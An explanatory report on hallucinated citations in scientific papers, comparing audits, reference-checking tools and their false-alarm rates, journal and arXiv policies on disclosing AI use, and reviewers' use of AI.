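Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on how computers process human language. Their software flagged 2,950 papers that cited at least one title it could not find. The researchers then searched for these references by hand and confirmed a false one in 295 papers. Of these, 20 were from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 were from 2025 (2.6%). At EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference in the study, the share was 3.7%. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, report that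 in 2026 ACL's organisers found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers they had already accepted.

Denny and colleagues found something similar in computing education. They searched papers from its largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, going back to 2021. They found no false references before 2025, 3 in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one.

Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. They found at least one invalid reference in 1.61% of the 2025 papers, compared with an average of 0.89% from 2020 to 2024. Some invalid references date from before people had LLMs. A security paper published in 2022 cites a talk at a 2021 conference whose programme contains no such talk. Sixteen other papers cite AugMix, a well-known method, under the same wrong title, presumably because the authors copied it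 from one another.

Authors can also pick up a false reference without using an LLM. Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent paper with an entry in Google Scholar, and at least two published papers cite it. An author who searched for the subject and copied the entry would make a mistake that looks exactly like an LLM's.

### A rate of 17% that became 0.14%

In January 2026, the researcher H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 recent survey papers about LLMs could not be traced. İlter rechecked the data after a reader asked how the figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of errors. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew the result in November and gave a corrected figure of 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

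The original audit had extracted references from PDF files, which often lose the spaces between words. When a paper's identifier ran into the text after it, the software treated the whole string as the identifier, failed to find it and reported the reference as fabricated. It also mistook pieces of tables for references, and it extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers. For the second audit, İlter used the papers' source files and checked the doubtful cases individually.

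The first audit labeled 939 references false, but none of them were among the 13 that were actually false. Nine of those 13 were in papers from which the audit had extracted no references.

This kind of mistake is easy to make because fabricated references are so rare. If a checker caught every fabricated reference but also wrongly flagged 1% of genuine ones, it would flag about 103 of İlter's 9,012 references, and about 90 of those would be genuine. An audit therefore needs either a person to check what the software flags, as in the conference studies, or a comparison with the rate before LLMs, as in Zhao's audit. The comparison cancels out errors that were equally common before and after 2022.

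İlter's 0.14%, which comes from individually judged references on arXiv, falls between the results of the two large audits. It is about a third of Zhao's estimate for arXiv and ten times the rate that Topaz's team found in biomedicine. The sample is small, though, with 11 of the 13 fabrications in two papers, and no second person checked İlter's judgements.

Nine of the 13 fabricated references combined parts of real papers with invented details. One cited the 2023 paper "Self-Refine" with its correct arXiv number but false authors and a longer title. Software that only checks whether the arXiv number exists would accept this reference.

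### What harm a false reference does

A fabricated reference makes a claim look supported by evidence. This matters most in medicine, where doctors rely on reviews of earlier studies. Other articles have already cited some of the fabricated works, and some appear in systematic reviews that inform patient care, according to *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, one of the institutions behind Topaz's audit. *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) warns that fabricated references could distort estimates of risk and clinical recommendations.

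Fabricated references are a danger to reviews, but probably a smaller one to meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials. Researchers doing a meta-analysis need each trial's numbers, and a trial that never took place has no report to take them from. Narrative reviews, which summarise the literature in prose, lack this safeguard. In Topaz's audit, review articles had 57% more fabricated references per paper than other articles did.

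The errors also spread. When a paper cites a non-existent work, search engines can create an entry for that work, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries in Google Scholar. Authors who check a reference there will find it and think it is real. Future LLMs may also learn the false reference from the papers that cite it. When Topaz's team finished its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

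A fabricated reference misplaces credit even when it misleads nobody. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in fabricated references had published 69% more papers than those named in comparable genuine references. The real references in the same papers were also skewed towards prominent authors, which suggests that an LLM chose some of these references too.

Authors who cite a paper that doesn't exist cannot have read it, so readers have reason to doubt that they read the others they cite. Zhao and colleagues think that citing real papers for claims they do not contain is a more common problem than citing fabricated ones, and much harder to detect. The arXiv rejections also suggest that false references are a sign of weaker work, because the moderators do not systematically check reference lists and so were presumably rejecting many of these papers for other faults.

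But a false reference does not show that a paper's results are wrong. Sakai and colleagues point out that reviewers accepted the affected conference papers for their substance, and argue that authors should be able to correct them without punishment. That seems reasonable for one bad reference in the background section of an experimental paper, but it is much less reasonable where the references are the evidence, as in a systematic review. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, argue that inventing a reference in such a paper can amount to inventing data.

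## Automated checks on manuscripts

Reviewers rarely look up every reference, and they can't tell whether another journal has received the same manuscript. Software can check both. It also flags many references, images and papers that have nothing wrong with them, so a person has to review the results.

Publishers used to rely mostly on trust and investigate a paper when somebody complained, but many now screen every submission. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), which draws on interviews with 18 experts at 13 publishing organisations, describes one publisher that runs its tools on manuscripts at submission, after revision and before acceptance. Another used a new tool to screen more than two million submissions in eight or nine months.

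### Copied text, altered images and paper mills

Journals have long checked manuscripts for copied text. Programs such as iThenticate compare a manuscript with a large collection of published work and mark matching passages. An editor must then decide whether each match matters, because authors often repeat standard descriptions of methods and may have posted the same paper as a preprint. LLMs weaken this check because they can reword a copied passage until little of it matches.

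The same program can help find fake references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the Review of International Political Economy, uses it to look for references that only partly match those in published papers, then checks them by hand. In January 2026, she rejected 25% of about 100 submissions because of fake references, according to *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a Nature feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026).

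*Science* checks text with iThenticate and figures with Proofig, according to Thorp's *Resisting AI slop* (2026). Proofig looks for duplicated, altered and AI-generated images, compares each figure with a large collection of published ones, and highlights suspicious areas. The company acknowledges in *Using Image Analysis to Reduce Desk Rejections* that some flags come from image compression, or from authors who reuse a figure legitimately and label it properly.

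Science's policy mainly concerns photographs that are easy to alter, such as microscope images and western blots, which show proteins separated in a gel. According to a notice from the University of Rhode Island, authors may justify a flagged image because false alarms are fairly common. Thorp does not say how many more altered images Science now catches.

Jana Christopher, who checks images for the publisher FEBS Press, said that 20% to 35% of manuscripts otherwise ready for publication were flagged for image problems, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Future of Image Integrity in Scientific Research* (2024). The figure doesn't separate fraud from honest mistakes or false alarms, but someone has to check every flagged manuscript.

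Checking images early can also save work. JCI, a medical research journal, began asking authors for the uncropped originals of their blots in 2012, and its staff compared them with the published versions by hand. The journal argues that screening images before publication greatly reduces later corrections, which also take up staff time.

Paper mills are harder to catch one manuscript at a time, because a mill can send the same paper to several publishers and each sees only its own copy. The publishers' association STM therefore runs a shared service, the Integrity Hub, that compares submissions across publishers. Publishers also look for suspicious email addresses, authors with earlier retractions, references to retracted papers and odd patterns in peer review. Each of these signs is weak evidence on its own, so STM describes systems that combine several and leave the decision to staff.

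In May 2024 the STM Integrity Hub was screening over 20,000 submissions a month (The Scholarly Kitchen, *The Research Integrity Hub*, 2024). By September 2025 it was screening 125,000 a month with 15 tools, and publishers were stopping about 1,000 of these, or 0.8%, on suspicion of paper-mill activity (STM, 2025). The figures don't show how many of the 1,000 came from paper mills, or how many other papers staff had to examine and clear.

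### What Science learned about missing data and code

Science requires authors to put their data and code in the paper or in a permanent public repository, with exceptions for reasons such as privacy. In 2024 it asked the company DataSeer to find out how many authors did so. DataSeer's software searched the full text of all 2,680 research papers Science published from 2021 to 2024. It looked for links to repositories, the reference numbers that repositories give to datasets, and supplementary files with words such as "dataset" in their names or descriptions. If a paper mentioned certain software or programming environments, DataSeer counted it as having produced code.

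Every paper had a statement about where to find the data, but only 69% had shared any. Another 6% had not generated or shared data. The remaining quarter or so seem to have withheld data, though some may have had a valid exception. Science (2025) published the results with comparable figures for two other publishers.

| | Science | PLOS | Taylor & Francis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that shared data anywhere | 69% | 74% | 24% |
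| Papers that shared data in a repository | 56% | 26% | 11% |
| Papers that shared code, among those that produced it | 41% | 29% | 8% |

The comparison is loose because Taylor & Francis publishes in many more fields, including the humanities. The 41% may also be too low, because a paper that only ran a standard statistics program could count as having produced code. A reviewer on PREreview, a platform for open reviews, considered the dataset good enough for the Science blog post based on it but not for a full scientific study, partly because some year-to-year changes are unexplained.

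Even so, the check was useful because it showed that authors often left out the numbers behind their graphs, and that some pointed readers to data that was not yet public when the paper came out. Science has decided to require the graph data starting in 2026. DataSeer also supplies the checklist software that Science has been testing, and according to STM its checklists were much more thorough than the ones authors had completed alone. But when a check finds a gap, an editor has to ask for the missing data, the author has to supply it and someone has to look at the new version.

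### How software checks a reference

References should be easier to check than images or data, because public databases list most published papers. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes CiteTracer, a system that follows the usual steps.

The software first extracts the reference list from the PDF. This often goes wrong, as it did in İlter's first audit. CiteTracer has an AI model compare the extracted text with an image of the page, correct misread characters and rejoin references that were split across columns or pages.

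It then parses each reference into fields such as title, authors, journal, year and identifier. A mistake here can make a real paper impossible to find, for example if the last author's name ends up in the title.

Next, CiteTracer searches for the cited paper. It starts with a store of references it has already verified and follows any link in the reference. If that fails, it queries eight scholarly sources at once and finally searches the web. It stops as soon as it has enough evidence that the reference is real, so most genuine references need little computing. A link that doesn't open is weak evidence of fabrication. Rao and colleagues built a tool to test web addresses, but it couldn't classify 10% to 20% of them, often because a website blocked automated visitors. When the researchers tried a sample of the unclassified addresses in an ordinary browser, 89% led to a live page or one that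 had only blocked the tool.

The software then scores how well the reference matches what it found. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a simple method that combines the comparisons into one score. A reference that scores 80 or more counts as verified, 60 to 79 as a partial match and anything lower as probably fabricated. A single score doesn't show which detail is wrong, so CiteTracer compares the fields separately. It also has a middle category for doubtful cases, such as an author's nickname or a blog post that no database lists.

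Finally, a person checks what the software has flagged. Sakai and colleagues searched for each suspicious reference by its identifier or link, if it had one, and then by title. They called it non-existent only if they found nothing, or if they found a similar paper but the reference had at least two important details wrong, such as the title and authors.

Manual checking matters even for the papers that software ranks as most suspicious. Naddaf and Quill's team at Nature worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells a reference checker, to screen more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The journalists then checked the 100 that the software ranked as most suspicious. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a work that didn't seem to exist. Another 22 had only genuine references. The journalists couldn't reach a conclusion about the other 13, some of which cited regional journals in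 languages other than English.

### How often the checkers are wrong

Badalova and Mayr tested five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified every reference by hand and found 33 faulty ones, including some that cited real papers but gave the wrong authors or journal.

| Checker | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
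| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the faulty references. Badalova and Mayr attribute these mistakes to errors in reading PDFs, incomplete databases, and tools that are hard to set up correctly. HalRef was built for papers in the format of one group of conferences, which may explain its poor results on other documents.

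These error rates would be a much bigger problem in ordinary papers, where few references are false. Suppose a journal runs RefChecker on a paper with 40 references and, as Zhao and colleagues estimated for biomedical papers in 2025, 0.27% of references are fabricated. The expected numbers are:

- fabricated references in the paper: 40 × 0.0027 = 0.11
- fabricated references that RefChecker catches: 0.11 × 32/33 = 0.1
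- genuine references that RefChecker flags: 39.9 × 36/71 = 20

An editor would have to check about 200 flags to find one fabricated reference. These false flags are a much bigger problem than missing a few fabrications, because fabricated references are so rare.

However, the test was small and difficult, so RefChecker may raise fewer false alarms in normal use. One document supplied 65 of the 104 references and 26 of the 33 faulty ones, so a single badly formatted reference list could have distorted the results.

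### Better checkers

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports a larger test, with 2,526 references and a wider range of systems. The systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of genuine references. The lowest rate came from a program that only checks whether a paper's identifier works, and it caught 22% of the faulty references. Claude Opus 4.7, working from memory, caught 91% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 15% of the genuine ones.

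Searching databases raised the share of faulty references that GPT-5.1 caught from 84% to 97%, but it also raised the share of genuine references it wrongly flagged from 41% to 48%. Kim and colleagues found that models with search tend to flag a reference as soon as one database returns nothing.

In their best system, a conventional program looks up each reference and passes only the uncertain ones to an LLM. The system caught 99% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones, or 5.8% on a second set. The table applies these results to 100 papers with 40 references each, containing about 11 fabricated references in total.

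| Checker | Fabricated references caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 10.5 | 2,020 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 5.9 | 1,120 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 from memory | 9.8 | 610 |
| Two-stage system | 10.7 | 150 |

Kim and colleagues treat the two-stage result as a best case, because they developed the program alongside the test. The genuine references were also easy to check. Most came from five large AI conferences that the databases cover well, and the software received them already separated into fields. Journal papers also cite books, reports and old articles, so a journal should expect more false alarms than the test produced.

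Other evidence shows that a low rate of false flags is possible in practice. Naddaf and Quill report that the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000 for people to check. That is 1.3% of the references, or about one flag for every two papers, so GPTZero can't have wrongly flagged more than roughly 1.3% of the genuine ones. The number of fabrications it missed is unknown.

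The organisers still had thousands of flags to check. Li and colleagues collected 807 fabricated references from 647 ICLR submissions that the organisers had rejected for containing them. If that list is nearly complete, only about one flag in 11 led to a confirmed fabrication, although many of the others were probably real papers with wrong details. CiteTracer detected 97.1% of the fabricated references collected from ICLR and another conference. That test couldn't measure false alarms because it included no genuine references, but in a separate test on 2,450 artificial cases the system was right 97.1% of the time.

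Checkers also look more useful when journals run them on submissions, where false references are more common. Grounded AI's co-founder told Nature that the company's software flags about ten times as many suspicious references in submissions as in published papers. If 2.7% of the references in submissions were fabricated, the two-stage system would find about one per paper and raise about 1.4 false alarms, so more than two in five of its flags would be correct. RefChecker would still raise about 20 false alarms for each fabrication it found.

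### Who does the extra work

If a person needs three minutes to resolve each flag, then at the lower rate of fabrication RefChecker's flags would take about 100 hours per 100 papers and the two-stage system's about eight. If two reviewers would each spend six hours on a paper, the two-stage system would save time overall by stopping one paper in 100 that an editor would otherwise have sent for review, while RefChecker would have to stop nine.

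Even a good checker can increase a journal's workload, because the journal's staff have to check the flags, while most of the time saved is that of unpaid reviewers or of people who would later have had to investigate and correct the published paper. Thorp complains that better papers don't save the journal Science money, but a check could still save time for science as a whole.

The savings depend on checking references before peer review, as Topaz's team recommends. IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's tool on submissions to all the journals it owns. PLOS was still considering system-wide checks in May 2026, according to Retraction Watch. Frontiers already flags about 5% of manuscripts for possible problems with references, including irrelevant, retracted and fabricated papers. Its head of research integrity, Elena Vicario, told Nature that some flagged cases turn out to be fine, which makes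 it difficult to measure how common the problems are.

Reference checkers disagree partly because they differ in what they count as an error. If an author cites a real paper but gives the wrong conference, one checker may report an error and another may accept the reference. Kim and colleagues found that changing the definition of an error changed which checker ranked first.

Strict checkers will flag many LLM-generated references, even when the papers are real. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the bibliographic details of 931 real papers. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. When the models revised their entries using records from publishers' databases, the share rose to 78.3%. Authors can check their references against these records before they submit, and they should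 settle doubtful ones faster than an editor because they know which papers they meant to cite.

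## Rules on disclosing AI use, and penalties

Journals can use software to find citations to papers that don't exist, but they depend on authors to tell them whether an LLM wrote the introduction, because software can't show this. Most leading journals now require a disclosure statement, yet very few published papers contain one.

### What authors must declare

Many journals take their rules from two bodies. Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), while the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals and publishers in every field. Neither punishes authors, so enforcement falls to journals and, in serious cases, universities.

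Neither body accepts an AI tool as an author. COPE (2023) reasons that software cannot take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. Better models don't weaken this argument, because it concerns who is accountable for the paper.

Both bodies also want authors to disclose their use of AI. ICMJE (2026) added a section on the subject to its recommendations in January. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says journals should ask authors at submission whether they used tools such as chatbots or image creators to produce the work. Authors who did must explain how in the cover letter and, where applicable, in the paper. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* says they should name the tool and its purpose, and applies the same principle to reviewers and editors. COPE wants the details in the Methods section or a similar place, and its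 rule covers images and data analysis as well as writing.

The rules differ more on help with language. ICMJE and COPE list no exception for it. Springer once told authors to report any LLM use in the Methods section, according to a table in *Top 100 Publishers’ Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Springer Nature now requires no declaration for "AI-assisted copy editing", and Elsevier exempts spell-checkers, grammar tools and reference managers, according to Balospe's *Journal policy landscape*. Both publishers ban AI-generated images, while ICMJE and COPE only want authors to declare them.

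According to Balospe's *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship*, the Science journals ask authors to mention AI use in the cover letter and again in the acknowledgments or methods, and do not allow them to cite sources that an AI tool wrote. Both Balospe fact-sheets are unsigned, and the compiler marks the Science quotations as unverified, so each journal's own page is a safer source. RheumNow reports that JAMA wants the statement in the acknowledgments. An author whose paper is rejected may have to rewrite the statement for each new journal.

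*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), later published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, is the largest survey of these rules. It covers the policies of 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their fields by impact factor. He and Bu used two LLMs to sort the policies and settled disagreements by hand.

| Policy in January 2025 | Journals | Share | Example |
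|---|---|---|---|
| Authors may use AI but must disclose it | 3,556 | 69.5% | Journal of World Prehistory |
| No policy on authors' use of AI in writing | 1,529 | 29.9% | – |
| Ban | 27 | 0.5% | Annals of Mathematics |
| Authors may use AI and need not disclose it | 2 | 0.04% | Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions |

Between January and October 2025, nearly 800 more journals began requiring disclosure of AI use. Most of them had said nothing on the subject in January. Some of the policies are copied from elsewhere. The Journal of World Prehistory, for example, uses COPE's wording almost unchanged.

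The journals are harder to classify than the table suggests. He and Bu count Annals of Mathematics as a journal that bans AI, because its editors don't consider papers "generated using AI products". A mathematician who wrote a proof and had an LLM correct the English could reasonably think the rule doesn't apply to the paper.

### Whether authors comply

He and Bu used the word-mixture method of Liang and colleagues to estimate the share of AI text in 5.2 million abstracts published between January 2021 and June 2025. The share rose by an average of about 4% a month in journals with an AI policy and 6% in journals without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test compares only about 30 monthly growth rates per group, so it could have missed a modest effect.

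The finding is weaker evidence that the policies failed than the title implies. Of the journals that require disclosure, 97% allow authors to use AI for writing and editing, so they have little reason to expect their policies to reduce AI use. He and Bu also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so they treated a journal that adopted one in late 2024 as having had it all along. They accept that the rules may be meant to regulate AI use rather than prevent it.

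Disclosure is therefore the better test of the policies. He and Bu obtained the full text of 164,579 papers, 75,172 of them published since 2023. They used software to search for the names of tools such as ChatGPT and Grammarly, and for phrases in which authors say they used an AI tool or thank one. This turned up 2,560 passages, many of them about AI as a subject or method of research. An LLM then picked out the passages in which authors disclosed using AI for writing. These came from 76 papers, about 0.1% of those published since 2023.

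The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. The sample includes only 4,513 papers from 2025, so the later figure represents fewer than 20 statements. He and Bu compared the rate with their estimate of AI text and calculated that one in 40 papers with signs of AI use disclosed it. If Siler's estimate that 57% of 2025 articles had AI help is closer to the truth, fewer than one in 130 disclosed it.

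Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures came from journals with an AI policy. About 70% of the journals have one, so this is roughly the share expected if policies did not affect whether authors disclose.

These figures undercount disclosures. Some journals collect the statement in a cover letter or web form that readers never see. The software also removed each paper's reference list, apparently along with everything after it, which is where some journals print acknowledgments. He and Bu also can't tell a paper that an LLM wrote from one whose grammar it corrected. Where a journal exempts copy-editing, an author who used an LLM only for that doesn't have to disclose it.

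Two research letters avoid the first two problems by counting what authors declared when submitting papers to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports that between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors disclosed AI use. That is about ten times the rate He and Bu found in published papers, which suggests that authors are more likely to disclose AI use when a journal asks them directly. But it is still far below any estimate of actual use.

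The exemption for copy-editing can't explain the whole gap either. In the JAMA Network letter, 68% of disclosures were for correcting or refining language. If the same share of undeclared use was language help, and every journal exempted it, 27 of He and Bu's 40 papers would have had nothing to declare. The other 13 should have made a statement, but only one did.

### Why authors stay silent

Avi Staiman trains researchers to use AI and owns a company that edits and translates their papers. In an essay for The Scholarly Kitchen, Staiman writes that the main reason researchers don't report their AI use to journals is fear, since any one of the several editors and reviewers who handle a paper could recommend rejection because they dislike AI. Staiman bases this on conversations with researchers rather than a survey, and the company sells help with the problem. But He and Bu offer the same explanation,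 and they cite a study of how disclosing AI use erodes trust.

Researchers have some reason to fear that disclosing AI use will hurt their chances of publication. Editors at Organization Science rejected papers with a lot of AI text far more often than others, though nobody knows how much the text itself influenced them. No published trial has sent editors the same paper with and without a disclosure statement, which would show how disclosure affects their decisions.

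Authors also don't know which uses of AI to disclose. Staiman describes researchers who wonder whether to report that an AI tool found papers for the introduction, or that it suggested the research question. One early-career researcher reports AI use only for tasks they could not have done without it. That rule is sensible, but it would leave out most of what ICMJE wants authors to declare. Some authors don't realise they are using AI, because companies such as Microsoft have built it into word processors and email. One reader of Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), who has a disability and has used voice-recognition software for years, would resent having to declare it alongside ChatGPT.

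Hiding AI use is also easier than disclosing it, because some rules demand a great deal of paperwork. According to Staiman, the Association for Computing Machinery asks for all the AI chats related to the research. Authors gain nothing by complying and risk little by not disclosing, because detectors can't prove how anyone used an LLM. Staiman's company is getting more requests from authors who want to remove the signs of AI from their manuscripts. Many of them consider AI writing a kind of plagiarism, so they hide it even from journals that allow it.

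Bu and He had described authors' reluctance to disclose AI use as a cautious approach, but "I would describe it as a lie," says Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, an article in The Scientist.

Glynn compares failing to disclose AI use to hiding a conflict of interest and wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" from disclosure, because the term has no clear boundary. *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* argues that hiding AI use can amount to falsifying research. That charge fits an author who hides an AI-generated analysis much better than one who hides help with English grammar.

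Publishers could make authors less afraid to disclose AI use and still get the information. Staiman wants publishers to state clearly whether AI use will affect how they review a paper. A journal could also collect the disclosure at submission and keep it from reviewers until the editor has decided. Reviewers would then lose a hint about what to check, but authors would have less reason to hide their AI use.

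### Retraction for undisclosed AI use

COPE's 2025 guidelines recommend that journals retract papers for "any form of misrepresentation", including fraud by paper mills and undisclosed involvement of AI, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. ICMJE's guidance is milder, advising that nondisclosure "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances" and leaving editors to decide which ones.

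*Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* includes an unofficial flow chart showing how an editor might apply COPE's advice. In the chart, journals correct a paper if the error is small, doesn't affect the conclusions and doesn't involve misconduct. They retract it if there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable or misrepresented, for instance through undisclosed use of AI. Read literally, this means that a journal could retract a sound paper whose authors forgot to mention ChatGPT, just as it could retract one with invented data.

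No publisher could apply the rule by retracting every paper that breaks it. Figures from He and Bu imply that about 17% of the text in early 2025 showed signs of AI, nearly all of it undeclared. The journals they studied published 1.6 million papers in 2024, so a similar share would be about 270,000 papers a year. Even if two-thirds of those needed no declaration, about 90,000 would remain, nine times as many as journals retracted in the record year of 2023. Retraction also punishes readers, because it removes usable findings from the literature.

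Journals rarely act even when the evidence is much stronger, as with the fabricated references that Topaz's team found. Conference organisers have been stricter, at least before publication, and those at ICLR rejected hundreds of submissions over such references. Rejecting a submission is much easier than retracting a paper, because organisers don't have to publish a notice or justify the decision to readers who have cited the paper.

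### arXiv's one-year ban

The toughest penalty comes from arXiv, a preprint server that hosts many papers before journals publish them. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an LLM wrote. His examples, reported by 404 Media, were fabricated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to change a summary. After the ban, they may post a paper on arXiv only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted it.

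The ban punishes authors for mistakes that no author who had read the paper would have left in, not for using AI or failing to disclose it. Dietterich bases it on arXiv's code of conduct, which makes each author responsible for the whole paper "irrespective of how the contents were generated", as quoted by Research Information. Moderators can therefore enforce the ban by finding such a mistake, without an AI detector.

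A leftover chatbot remark meets that standard, but a false reference may not, because authors sometimes copy false references from other papers or from Google Scholar. That is careless, but it may not involve an LLM. İlter's withdrawn audit also shows why moderators should look up each reference by hand before they ban anyone.

Supporters think the ban will mostly punish people who deserve it. Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, says in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that the ban is aimed mainly at paper mills and that authors can appeal. Other scholars think a one-year ban is too harsh for a first offence.

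Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubts that arXiv can enforce its rule. Staff have to judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv acts on only a few cases to save work, careless authors have little to fear. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, so if only 1% contained a false reference, moderators would have about 400 cases to judge that month.

Selective enforcement can still deter people if the penalty is large enough. A one-year ban from posting on arXiv is a serious penalty in computer science, where, as Richardson says, having a complete paper there can itself bring status. It matters much less to a biologist who posts elsewhere, and probably less still to a paper mill that can submit under another name.

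### arXiv's cap on submissions

In October 2026 arXiv introduced a second measure, a submission limit for everyone. An author may now submit at most two papers per calendar month and have at most three under consideration at once. arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), calls the policy a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools. Before AI, the time it took to write a paper limited how many one person could submit, and moderators dealt individually with the few who submitted far more.

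Submissions to arXiv nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Dietterich says that a relatively small proportion of authors send in many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the volunteer moderators' time. As a result, other authors' papers "can be delayed for days or weeks". Thorp describes this kind of bottleneck, but arXiv has not published the number of delayed papers.

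The cap counts rejected papers, as theHigherGeometer (2026) notes on Mastodon, so an author who submits two weak papers at the start of the month has used up the allowance. This gives authors a reason to choose carefully. But the cap does not count papers that a co-author submits, and the astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit.

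Submissions rose again in October, by 4% to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Monthly growth had averaged about 3% over the previous two years, so the cap has made no visible difference to the total so far. One month is too short to judge, and the total is the wrong measure because most authors never submit three papers in a month. The cap is meant to stop a few people from using up the moderators' time, so better measures would be the number of papers prolific submitters sent in and the time everyone else waited.

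The cap is easy for arXiv to enforce, since software can count submissions and nobody has to decide whether an LLM wrote anything. But it applies equally to careful and careless authors. A researcher who uses AI to finish four good papers in a month has to delay two of them or ask a colleague to submit them.

Earlier restrictions affected newcomers more. Since January 2026, first-time arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author. Before that, an academic email address was enough. A commenter on Staiman's essay fears that such rules bring back an "old boys club", and Kusumegi and colleagues have the same worry about journal editors.

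### Disclosure or liability

Another approach is to hold authors responsible for errors, whatever caused them, without requiring them to disclose AI use. The Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions doesn't ask for disclosure because its staff can't screen for AI use consistently. The Journal of the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists makes disclosure optional and tells authors that they are responsible for coding errors, incorrect facts and plagiarised text that an AI tool produces.

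This has clear advantages. A wrong drug dose does the same harm whether it came from an LLM or a tired author. Editors can show that a dose is wrong, but they usually can't tell who or what wrote the sentence. Authors who use AI carefully aren't penalized, and no one gains by hiding their use of it. A commenter on Staiman's essay argues that authors can't blame AI for mistakes because they are responsible for every word they submit.

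According to Futurism's *Check Your Work* (2026), a vocal minority of academics argue that they should be able to use AI to write original research without being liable for its hallucinations. This is hard to defend, because authors know the work best and have the most to gain from the paper. If they don't have to check it, the job falls to unpaid reviewers.

But holding authors liable works only for errors that someone can find. Staiman, answering a reviewer who would judge papers by their quality alone, warns that even good reviewers will miss some problems that AI introduces. If a coding agent tried dozens of analyses, the paper may contain no mistake to hold the author liable for. Readers can account for those attempts only if the author tells them what the agent did. For instance, Gunsilius and colleagues' method for correcting p-values reruns the agent, so it requires the agent's prompt.

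COPE and ICMJE already combine both approaches by holding authors responsible for the whole paper and requiring disclosure. But most journals ask for one general statement, which authors mostly use to report help with their English. Readers learn very little from that now that LLMs help write most papers in some fields. Glynn's comparison with conflicts of interest is much stronger for data analysis, where knowing that an agent ran 60 models would change how much a reader trusts the result.

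Journals could therefore stop requiring authors to disclose AI use in writing and ask for more detail about its use in analysis. Glynn's objection to exemptions is weaker here, because data analysis is easier to distinguish from writing than light editing is from heavy editing. This would add little work for authors, since a coding agent can log the code it runs and authors could submit the log with their data.

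## Reviewers who use AI

Journals are stricter about AI use by reviewers than by authors, because reviewers handle unpublished work. Many reviewers use LLMs anyway, mostly to tidy their own writing.

### What reviewers use AI for

Frontiers surveyed reviewers in 2025 and found that 53% used AI tools. The share was 77% in China, 46% in Europe and 31% in North America, according to *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), a summary by NISO, an American standards body for publishers and libraries. Of those who used AI, 59% used it to help write their reports, 29% to summarise manuscripts and 28% to look for signs of misconduct.

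NISO also misreads a 24% figure as the share of reviewers who had used AI for reviewing in 2024, which would mean that use doubled within a year. In Frontiers' white paper *Unlocking AI's Untapped Potential* (2025), the 24% are reviewers who had increased their use over the previous year, and regular use was still limited.

Physical scientists reported less use. IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) describes a survey of 348 of them, in which 113 (32%) had used AI to help with a review. About half of the 113 had used it in more than one way.

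| Use of AI | Reviewers (of 113) |
|---|---|
| Improving the flow and grammar of a finished review | 73 |
| Summarising the paper | 46 |
| Translating a review into English | 30 |
| Turning notes into a longer review | 15 |
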